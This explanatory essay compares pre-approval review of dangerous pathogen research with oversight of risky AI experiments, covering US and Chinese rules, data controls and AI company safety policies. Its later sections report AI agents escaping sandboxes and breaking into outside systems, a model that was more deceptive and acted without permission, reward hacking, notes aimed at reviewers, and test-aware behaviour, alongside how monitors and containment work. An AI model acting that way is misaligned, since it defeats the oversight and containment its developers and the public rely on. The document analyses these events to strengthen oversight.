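The ban covers only federal funding. The policy lets a university that takes federal life-science money do DGOF work with private funds, but the university must report that work to its main federal funder every year. A company with no federal grants doesn't have to report. The policy "strongly" encourages such companies to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that if they don't, it may count against them when they later seek federal money.

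The White House acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research in the United States would need further legislation. A group of officials from several agencies is to consider rules for private research.

Purely computational work is outside the ban as well. Researchers may use federal money to build biological models and software, or to design new forms of a biological agent on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The usual rules apply once a proposal includes making or modifying the agent in a laboratory. A team could therefore train an AI model that designs viruses without DGOF review, but would need to assess the first virus it planned to build.

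The distinction is reasonable because a file can't infect anyone, and much ordinary biology now depends on computer models. But a file is easy to copy, and a working design for a dangerous virus is an information hazard, which the policy counts as a possible harm to society. The White House science office is to convene another group to monitor work that combines biology and AI, but the policy gives that group no power to review individual projects.

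The rule for foreign research is much blunter. Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or research abroad by an institution or person of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. Officials must keep lists of these countries, institutions and people, and update them at least once a year. For research in other countries with weak oversight, agencies assess the project's risk and the institution's ability to supervise it.

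### Too lax or too strict

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who wanted tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for more control of risky pathogen research, told the journal Science that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reprints an excerpt with his remarks and those of the immunologist Gigi Gronvall.

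The policy's wording supports Lipsitch's point. A laboratory might grow tuberculosis bacteria in a new antibiotic to find out which mutations protect them. This deliberately produces resistance to a useful drug, which is on the list of outcomes, and an escaped resistant strain could harm public health. A strict reviewer could call this prohibited research, while a lenient one could clear it without national review, reasoning that a single resistant strain in a secure laboratory is unlikely to affect society as a whole. Doctors need the results to use the antibiotic well, and the footnote on benefits doesn't settle how much that should count.

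Lipsitch had been much happier with the 2024 policy, which kept a longer list of agents. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that he gave it an A minus and found it clearer and more specific than earlier guidance, but disliked its secrecy. When the executive order came out a year later, he cautiously supported it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other scientists were already objecting that the order was vague and too broad, so the drafters had more than a year's notice of the problem.

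Gronvall went further than Lipsitch. She thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. It is hard to prove what the drafters intended, but the incentives encourage caution. An investigator who wrongly attests that a project is safe risks five years without federal money, whereas reporting a harmless project delays it by some months for review. Many will report anything doubtful, which could swamp the national panel with minor cases. Others will choose a different project, and the panel would have no record of the work they avoided.

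The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but expects that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. The policy exempts the development of "essential" medical products and countermeasures but doesn't define "essential", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers basic research that might lead to a vaccine in ten years.

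In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) replied to a similar argument by W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who had defended gain-of-function research in the Baltimore Sun. He accused them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and challenged them to name one case in which the dangerous kind had helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He also stressed that scientists must keep studying dangerous natural viruses. His challenge is a fair one for defenders of the ferret experiments, but it helps less with the tuberculosis laboratory, because nobody can be sure which kind of work that laboratory does.

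Wain-Hobson's better argument is that no number of lists could cover everything biologists will come up with, so someone has to consider the unusual cases individually. He therefore welcomes the grey area, the category of potential DGOF. His argument is a strong reason to have a panel with discretion. It is also compatible with listing some agents that always go to the panel and using a risk criterion for everything else.

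A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The policy has the funding agencies and other relevant departments set up the panel, but it doesn't specify how they should pick the members. The panel must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Calling the panel "third-party" overstates its independence, because the funders set it up and it includes government officials.

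### RAND's call for objective criteria

On 2 September, RAND published a working paper meant to address the vague definitions. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined, objective criteria for DGOF research. The framework builds on RAND's earlier work on high-risk research and is meant to help AI systems and human experts review proposals. RAND started the project independently and circulated the paper for informal peer review, so agencies are not obliged to use it.

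Defined criteria could settle the dispute between the two reviewers who agreed on a 5% chance. If the guidance set the threshold for "substantial" at 10%, both would send the project to the national panel. A figure for deaths, hospital admissions or economic losses would likewise define "significant negative societal consequences". The panel could then publish its reasoning in a form other universities could follow, and similar projects would be more likely to get similar answers.

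Such criteria would help much less when reviewers disagree about the forecast. One virologist may put the chance that a bat virus adapts to human cells at 1%, and another at 20%. With a threshold of 10%, the outcome would depend on whose estimate is used, and reviewers would still not know which is right. Applicants may also learn to write proposals that score just below the threshold, which would bring back some of the box-ticking that the government wanted to end.

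The obvious test would be to have several reviewers assess the same proposals separately, some using the criteria and some using only the policy's definitions, and compare how often reviewers within each group agree. Researchers have done little of this with real dual-use projects. Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, but frequent disagreement would be a serious problem for a policy that can end a scientist's funding.

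### What was in place by December 2026

The policy's deadlines run from "issuance", which could mean the date on the document or the date of its release. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) uses the release date.

| What is due | Days allowed | From 20 July | From 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| National review body | 90 | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
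| Agencies' guidance to institutions | 120 | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Institutional review entities and designated officials | 180 | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

On either count, the review body and the guidance should have been in place by December. There is little evidence on whether they were. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, summarises the policy and mentions neither a working review body nor any agency guidance, but a short summary could easily leave them out. The policy also sets conflicting deadlines for the guidance. Its opening section gives departments 180 days to issue it, and a later section gives funding agencies 120, so an agency that relied on the longer period could still be on time in December.

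The delay matters most to scientists whose work NIH has already stopped. NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on the day of the release, kept the pause on every project the agency had identified as potentially dangerous under its 2025 notices. The pause is to end when agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. NIH would then process the projects under the new policy, which might still lead to a refusal. In early September, NIH still listed the projects as paused.

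Some of these projects could wait well into 2027. A university must have its procedures in place before it can send a potential DGOF proposal to a federal agency. If the university finished them on 16 January and the national panel received a complete file the same day, a review that took the full 90 days would end on 16 April, almost two years after the executive order.

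## Which proposals and rules apply two-step review to AI research?

The US biology policy generally does not cover projects carried out entirely on a computer. China's rules cover software-only projects, and since December 2023 they have required two reviews before some of these projects can begin. Outside China, the closest examples are a scheme at Stanford University and proposals that no government has enacted.

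### China's 2023 measures

China's 2026 AI rules are a specialised version of a general regulation, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other official bodies issued in 2023. The general regulation applies to universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies. An organisation that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive ethical areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from other organisations.

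A project needs a second review if it involves any of seven listed activities. Four are in biology and medicine, including growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells. The other three cover AI: human–machine systems, systems that can influence public opinion, and automated decision-making "with a high degree of autonomy" where safety or health is at risk.

Suppose a private company wants to develop an AI system that shuts valves at a chemical plant without asking an operator. The project leader assesses the ethical risks and applies to the company's committee, which can approve the project only by a two-thirds majority of the members present. The committee also decides whether the project is on the list. This one clearly is, so the company sends the file to its provincial government, which convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may be from the company's committee.

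When they check the committee's opinion, the experts must take account of "the actual situation of China's S&T development", which allows them to approve a project because the country needs the technology. Their opinion needs the support of two-thirds of the whole panel, so a panel of five needs four votes to either approve or reject the valve project. If the experts split three to two, they can't issue an opinion, and the measures include no procedure for that case.

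The company's committee formally makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion. But the section on penalties makes it a violation to carry out a listed activity "without having passed" both the ethics review and the expert review. A company that went ahead after the experts said no would have passed only the ethics review, so on this reading the experts have a veto. The measures leave the size of the penalty to other laws.

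After approval, the company has 30 days to enter the project in a national register. In most cases, its committee must recheck the project at least every six months. The committee can also suspend or end the project. If the risks change significantly, the project goes through both reviews again.

The weak point is the committee's power to decide which projects the list covers. A company might conclude that its system has only moderate autonomy, and the provincial experts would never see the file. The American panel can audit a sample of the projects researchers cleared themselves. The Chinese measures provide for no such audit, although anyone may file a complaint and the authorities have a general duty to supervise.

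### What changed in the AI-specific rules

China published a draft of its AI-specific rules in August 2025. The draft, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has the same three AI entries as the 2023 list. The final version of 2026 has them too. Neither version adds the missing hazards, such as cyberattacks.

The final text changed what applicants have to write. Under the draft, a project leader had to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final text, in Geopolitechs' translation, refers to risks from "the expected application of artificial intelligence technology". For a model that finds security holes in software, the expected application is repairing them, but the main danger is that somebody will exploit them. A committee can still ask about misuse, because it must weigh the project's risks against its benefits, but the form no longer prompts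 the applicant to raise it.

Organisations without a capable committee can hire a government-backed service centre to review their projects, and a province can delegate the expert review to such a centre. The final rules also forbid one centre from doing both reviews for the same project, which the draft's provisions on these centres did not rule out.

The final rules also let some projects skip the expert review. A developer may not need this second review if the government already requires registration, filing or approval for an AI service and checks its ethics as part of that process. The exemption covers generative AI, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for technology that produces synthetic media. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

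This exemption could remove many of the most capable models from expert review, because a chatbot is a generative AI service and plausibly also a system that can influence public opinion. The developer would still need its own committee's approval before starting, but the official check would come when the company files the service, usually after it has trained the model. China's filing rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so a model that a company uses only internally would not qualify for the exemption on that basis. It would need expert review only if it matched one of the three entries.

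### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed recent proposal for two-step review applies one stage earlier, to the data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controls on new laboratory data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. They note that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA.

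They base their case on a few experiments with biological AI models, which learn patterns in genes or proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. ESM3, a protein model, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and it was poor at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans.

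The proposal sorts data into five levels:

| Level | What an AI model might learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing listed below; most biological data is here | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users prove their identity |
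| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Approval for each use |
| 4 | How to make possible pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Pre-screening |

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how thousands of mutations in a flu protein affect how antibodies bind to it. The principal investigator classifies the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple official tool. Flu can cause pandemics, and antibody binding is one of the paper's examples for level 4. An institutional or regional committee then checks the classification within a guaranteed time.

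The second reviewer would be a new national body, the Pathogen Data Board. Its rules would name a subset of "more concerning experiment types" that it would review itself. Bloomfield and colleagues don't tie this subset to a particular level. At level 4, "pre-screening" is a condition of access to the data. They don't say whether the Board could forbid an experiment or only decide how tightly to guard the results. In either case, researchers could appeal to an independent body.

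Once the flu data existed, AI developers would have to send their code to a trusted research environment rather than download the data. This is a secure computer system that holds the data and checks what leaves. Such systems already handle health records, including in England and Wales. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also keep the weights of any model trained there. This would need far more computing power than most existing environments have, so under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared one.

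Bloomfield and colleagues draw several lessons from the history of biology oversight. They want the rules to cover private laboratories, since most American rules bind only laboratories that take federal money. They also want a neutral reviewer, because NIH funds much of the research it oversees and leaves day-to-day checks to the institutions doing the research. They criticize the old dual-use policy for making scientists judge whether a more infectious pathogen was "reasonably anticipated", a test they consider too vague.

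The proposal's own levels have the same problem for now, because each is defined as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI model certain things. The Board is meant to fix this by turning the definitions into objective entries that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Experts would judge the risk when they write the list, and laboratories would only have to look up their data. This is sensible if the experts can keep the list up to date.

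The paper's levels are based on the assumption that models need measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and according to the paper, the framework would need revision if this works well in general. The rules would also cover only newly created data, so anything already public would remain available for training. They would not apply to hacking models or other AI systems that aren't trained on data about viruses.

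### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's scheme covers a much wider range of harms and has been used in practice. The Ethics and Society Review began as a condition of grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Researchers add a short statement to their proposal that describes the main risks to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit, then sends those it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from across the university. The panel may ask for changes or discuss the project with the researchers. The institute doesn't release the money until the review is complete.

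*ESR* (2021), a paper by the people who built the scheme, covers its first year and 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed after going through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again.

These results are encouraging, since the review could have been a formality. But they rely on what researchers said about their own work, and there was no comparison group without the review. The scheme's reach is also limited to the university, because both reviewers belong to Stanford and a researcher who disliked the panel's advice could seek funding elsewhere. Such a panel couldn't withhold funding from an AI company that pays for its own experiments.

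### Bans and licences

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is unusual because it could restrict an algorithm that trains strong models on ordinary computers, even if the models themselves are harmless, since others could use the algorithm to evade the limits on chips.

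The draft relies mainly on prohibition, so it resembles the American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research more than it resembles the review of doubtful cases. Someone would still have to decide which projects fall within the ban. That is hard because a team might develop a method for making training cheaper only to reduce its electricity bill.

Most other proposals for advance approval have a single review step. Under both ControlAI's proposed licence for large training runs and the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, developers would go directly to a government body. Whether they need approval would depend on the amount of computing power or how advanced the model is, not on the type of experiment.

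The systems with two separate reviews compare as follows.

| System | First reviewer | What triggers the second review | Second reviewer | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures (in force) | The organisation's ethics committee | The project is one of seven listed activities, three of them in AI | Experts convened by a province or ministry | Probably, because starting without passing both reviews is a violation |
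| China's 2026 AI rules (in force) | The organisation's committee or a hired service centre | One of three listed AI activities, with an exemption for some regulated services | Experts convened by a province or ministry, which may use a different service centre | Probably, for the same reason |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | An institutional or regional committee, after the investigator classifies the data | An experiment type that the national board names | The Pathogen Data Board | Not specified |
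| Ethics and Society Review (Stanford) | The funder's scientific reviewers | The funder wants to support the project | A faculty panel | It can hold up the grant, but can't prevent work with other money |

### Is testing a dangerous model like gain-of-function research?

People who want national review of AI experiments often compare dangerous-capability testing with gain-of-function research. In both, scientists may deliberately bring out a harmful ability in order to study it. The comparison fits some AI tests well.

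In one example, some of the researchers who worked on the data-level proposal fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, to test whether the gap in its training data gave lasting protection. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the model then became better at predicting human-infecting viruses it had not seen. It was also better than the original model at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

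This experiment is much like passing bird flu between ferrets. The team set out to produce an ability that the original model lacked, and the result was useful and worrying. If the 2026 US policy treated models like microbes, a reviewer might well put this experiment in the prohibited category, because the team was seeking the dangerous outcome. But the policy's review doesn't apply to domestic work like this, because the team didn't make a virus.

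But Evo 2 is an open model, so anyone can download its weights. If a national panel had stopped the experiment, someone with bad intentions could still have fine-tuned them, and defenders would not have known how weak the protection was. A panel that refuses the ferret experiment is more likely to prevent the danger, because few laboratories could do the work.

Copying also changes what containment has to achieve. A laboratory can destroy its stock of a virus at the end of a project, and a developer can delete a modified model, but deleting the model does not remove stolen copies. Someone who copies the file has everything the developer had, whereas someone who steals a virus needs the skill to keep it alive and grow it. A virus is harder to control in other ways, because it can spread from one infected worker without anyone's help. A stolen model does nothing until someone runs it, and the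 largest models need a lot of expensive hardware. That difference shrinks if a model can break into other computers and run itself there.

A biosafety committee's usual tools apply only partly to AI research. Sealed rooms and protective suits correspond roughly to isolated networks and limits on what the model can reach. Biologists have less need for anything like secure storage of model weights, although published genetic sequences pose a similar problem because anyone can copy them too.

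The bigger difference is that an AI test may itself be the safeguard. If virologists cancel the ferret experiment, the virus they would have made doesn't exist, at least until nature produces something similar. If an AI company cancels a test of whether its new model can attack computer networks, the model keeps whatever skill it has, and the company doesn't know about it. Suppose a national panel took 90 days to approve the test, as the American biology panel may. Staff could spend that time using the model to write code on the company's own network, which might be more dangerous than the test.

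Defenders of gain-of-function research make the related argument that bird flu might acquire the same mutations in the wild, and that health officials who know which mutations matter can watch for them. That argument depends on whether the mutations arise in nature. The AI company's case is stronger because the model is already on its servers.

Some capability tests may still need review. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a test can harm outsiders even when its purpose is safety. Asking a finished model questions about viruses measures what it already knows, but fine-tuning it on virus data, or training it for weeks to evade its safeguards, creates a more dangerous model that somebody then has to guard or delete.

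For a test that only measures an existing model, I think a reviewer should ask whether the model can escape and how soon the test can start. For an experiment that makes a model more dangerous, the reviewer should also ask whether the team could learn the same thing with a weaker model. If biology's list of dual-use experiments is adapted to AI without this distinction, it will discourage developers from looking for problems.

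### Why human-subjects boards don't fill the gap

Universities already have committees that review research before it starts, and these might also be able to review risky AI experiments. In the United States they are called institutional review boards. They protect the people who take part in studies, for instance by checking that participants have given informed consent.

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares these boards with other ways of reviewing research ethics. The boards look mainly at direct effects on participants and much less at what others might later do with the results. Under US federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a research risk.

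A university team might train a model to attack computer networks. If the training uses only simulated networks and no personal data, it involves no human subjects and the board has nothing to review. If the team then recruits 20 students to see whether the model helps them break into a practice network, the board will consider the students' consent, payment and privacy. The danger the model poses to everyone else is outside the board's remit.

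A government could widen that remit, but the boards' record is mixed even on their present task. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which different boards reached very different decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues write that board members regularly have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of studies far outside their expertise. A committee of doctors and social scientists would be poorly qualified to judge whether a training environment is secure. Many AI companies would also remain outside the system, since the federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or regulates.

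Academic conferences review research for wider harms, but only after the work is finished. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked authors to describe the broader impact of their research. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers the advisers received, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. Like the biosecurity board that saw the bird flu papers before publication, these reviewers can affect what gets published. Many experiments at AI companies, however, never become conference papers.

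Funders can step in earlier, but they mostly ask applicants about benefits. Prunkl and colleagues describe an exception, in which a British research council asked nanoscientists to list any environmental, health or social risks their projects might create. Most applicants wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had no guidance on assessing wider impacts and felt "out of their depth". The teams that went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

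## How do AI developers review risky experiments now?

A few companies run most frontier AI experiments. They review these experiments themselves, and usually no one else does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on severe risks, but they designed these policies mainly to decide whether a model is safe to release. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests. Both companies then paused some of their experiments, and OpenAI proposed a formal review of training runs.

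### Policies built mainly around release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases review on what a model can do. A model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An experiment that might make a weaker model dangerous would not trigger these requirements until the model reached the relevant level.

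At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models used internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic also keeps a legal framework separate from its own policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a warning that a company can write one document for the law and another that it actually follows.

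By November 2026, OpenAI was dividing a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, practical use by its own staff, and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This requirement covers some internal use that a rule about releases would miss. For GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before more staff could use it. But a review between stages doesn't identify risky experiments within the research stage. OpenAI also says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, without specifying which ones.

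Anthropic's main policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Many readers took earlier versions as a promise to pause development under some conditions, even if competitors carried on. Version 3.0 instead has a public list of safety goals, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "no hard commitments". Anthropic also promises to report on risks every three to six months, which is too infrequent for deciding whether a particular training run should start.

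Anthropic's most detailed review of experiments covers individual RL environments, which are tasks that a model practises on, together with their tools and scoring rules. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of every environment before and during training, with a person to judge the ones it flags. By spring 2026, staff were building environments faster than this system could check them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments, for problems ranging from broken tasks to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Each one had to be fixed and recertified before another training run.

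*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with the OpenAI and Anthropic policies. According to the original version, from August 2024, all three companies set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate, and they typically planned evaluations during training and both before and after release. They also intended to explore oversight by boards or outside organisations, but this is much weaker than naming a reviewer with the power to stop a run.

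### A safety case before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in terms of a system's safety to deploy, as safety-critical industries generally have. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

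On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models develop new abilities as they improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

Every frontier RL run needs the documentation, whether or not anyone thinks it is dangerous, so the trigger is close to a listed category, though somebody still has to decide which runs count as "frontier". The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports.

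A team that wanted to continue training a coding model would have to justify this in three areas. The first is alignment training, where the team must show that it isn't rewarding bad behaviour. In a Chinese-language report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes software and people reviewing the training data, and AI agents finding and repairing faulty environments. The team must also track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants to set thresholds at which such behaviour would block the run. It also wants to stop automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from human monitors.

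The second area is containment. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the team has to show that the sandbox and the systems around it can contain the model. OpenAI suggests having partly trained versions of frontier models attack these defences, including every service the model could reach during training. Such a test could go wrong, so it needs its own safety analysis first. Records of the agents' actions go into storage that nobody can alter.

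The third is monitoring. The system should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means some false alarms. An urgent alert goes to a person on call, and if nobody responds within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone else at OpenAI then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can reportedly veto the run. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to start its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

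These vetoes would give safety staff more power than they have under the Preparedness Framework, where leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation. But every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff too, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. thezvi also argues that a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, and doubts that all the listed measures together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

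The guidelines could also lead to the "checkbox compliance" that weakened biology's 15-agent list. A team could complete every item and still miss a danger that nobody had listed. The dissent report is the best protection against this, as long as its writer has enough time and access to look beyond the team's argument.

OpenAI was already implementing the guidelines when it published them, and in November it listed safety cases among its new processes. Outsiders would need to see a completed safety case and the dissent to judge how demanding the review is.

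### What the companies paused

The pauses of 2026 give some idea of how company reviewers sort experiments under pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, is the main account of the company's holds that summer.

| Paused work | What came before the restart |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A check of each workload, and in some cases further changes |
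| OpenAI: RL training on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Better isolation and an automated detector that blocks escape attempts; new rules for outside testers |
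| Anthropic: "higher-risk" RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | A similar detector; at the end of August some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better detector |

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the first group of runs immediately. Staff could identify these runs by category, without estimating how much harm each might do. They then reviewed the workloads one at a time and used their judgement to decide which could safely resume.

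OpenAI set the strictest requirements for work involving Astra and for all other cyber-related work. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold in August until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. The largest run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic relied more on judgement from the start. In the main text of its post, Anthropic doesn't explain how staff decided which RL environments were "higher-risk", so outsiders can't tell whether another reviewer would have chosen the same ones. It was much more specific about restarting cyber evaluations. By default, outside testers now have to use a sealed sandbox with no internet access, check it before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape it under close supervision first. They also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because a model with an impossible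 task may look for a way around the limits.

In July, OpenAI used a more direct test before letting staff resume using a model it had paused internally. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum, but it reveals little about new kinds of failure, and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards.

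The summer's safeguards didn't prevent another pause. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. By 23 October, OpenAI was discussing resuming frontier training with stronger defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In November, it said that the responsible approach for now was to train frontier models with no live internet access. Checking that a model has no live internet access is much easier than judging whether a particular connection is safe.

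Both companies continued other work throughout. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the summer's measures as pauses in the parts of the process that each company couldn't yet trust. That description fits what the companies disclosed.

Developers can also continue experimenting with a model that fails a release review. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI still hoped to do more RL training on the same base model, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi.

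### The company's conflict of interest

A company that reviews its own experiments loses time and money when it stops one. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it reports substantial delays to research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees the companies will give themselves enough time under market pressure. It also lists recent departures from OpenAI, including the heads of ethics and safety systems. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the departures aren't evidence that anyone overruled them. However, the company chooses who can veto an experiment, and the strength of the veto depends on that person.

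Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the situation with that of Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broadly agrees, writing in a passage quoted by thezvi that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Amodei also sees incentives in the other direction. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well encourage visible practices, but it will do less to improve decisions that outsiders never learn about, such as whether a reviewer lets a doubtful RL environment back into training.

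The best argument for company review is that only insiders know the experiments well enough. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when the task hadn't mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training and changed the environments before resuming. An outside committee reviewing a written plan could hardly have predicted either behavior, because both appeared during the run.

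Insiders can also act faster than outside reviewers. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The American biology panel has 90 days to review a proposal. A national body could set conditions before a run starts, but someone at the company has to make decisions such as whether to pause it while it is under way.

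That is a good reason to include insiders in the review, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them the final decision. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. The reviewers may have made honest mistakes, especially if the detector often raised false alarms. Anthropic also concedes that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The staff had the technical knowledge in both cases. A second reviewer who checked a sample of the dismissed warnings might have found the first problem sooner.

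### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction of Amodei's essay but said the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

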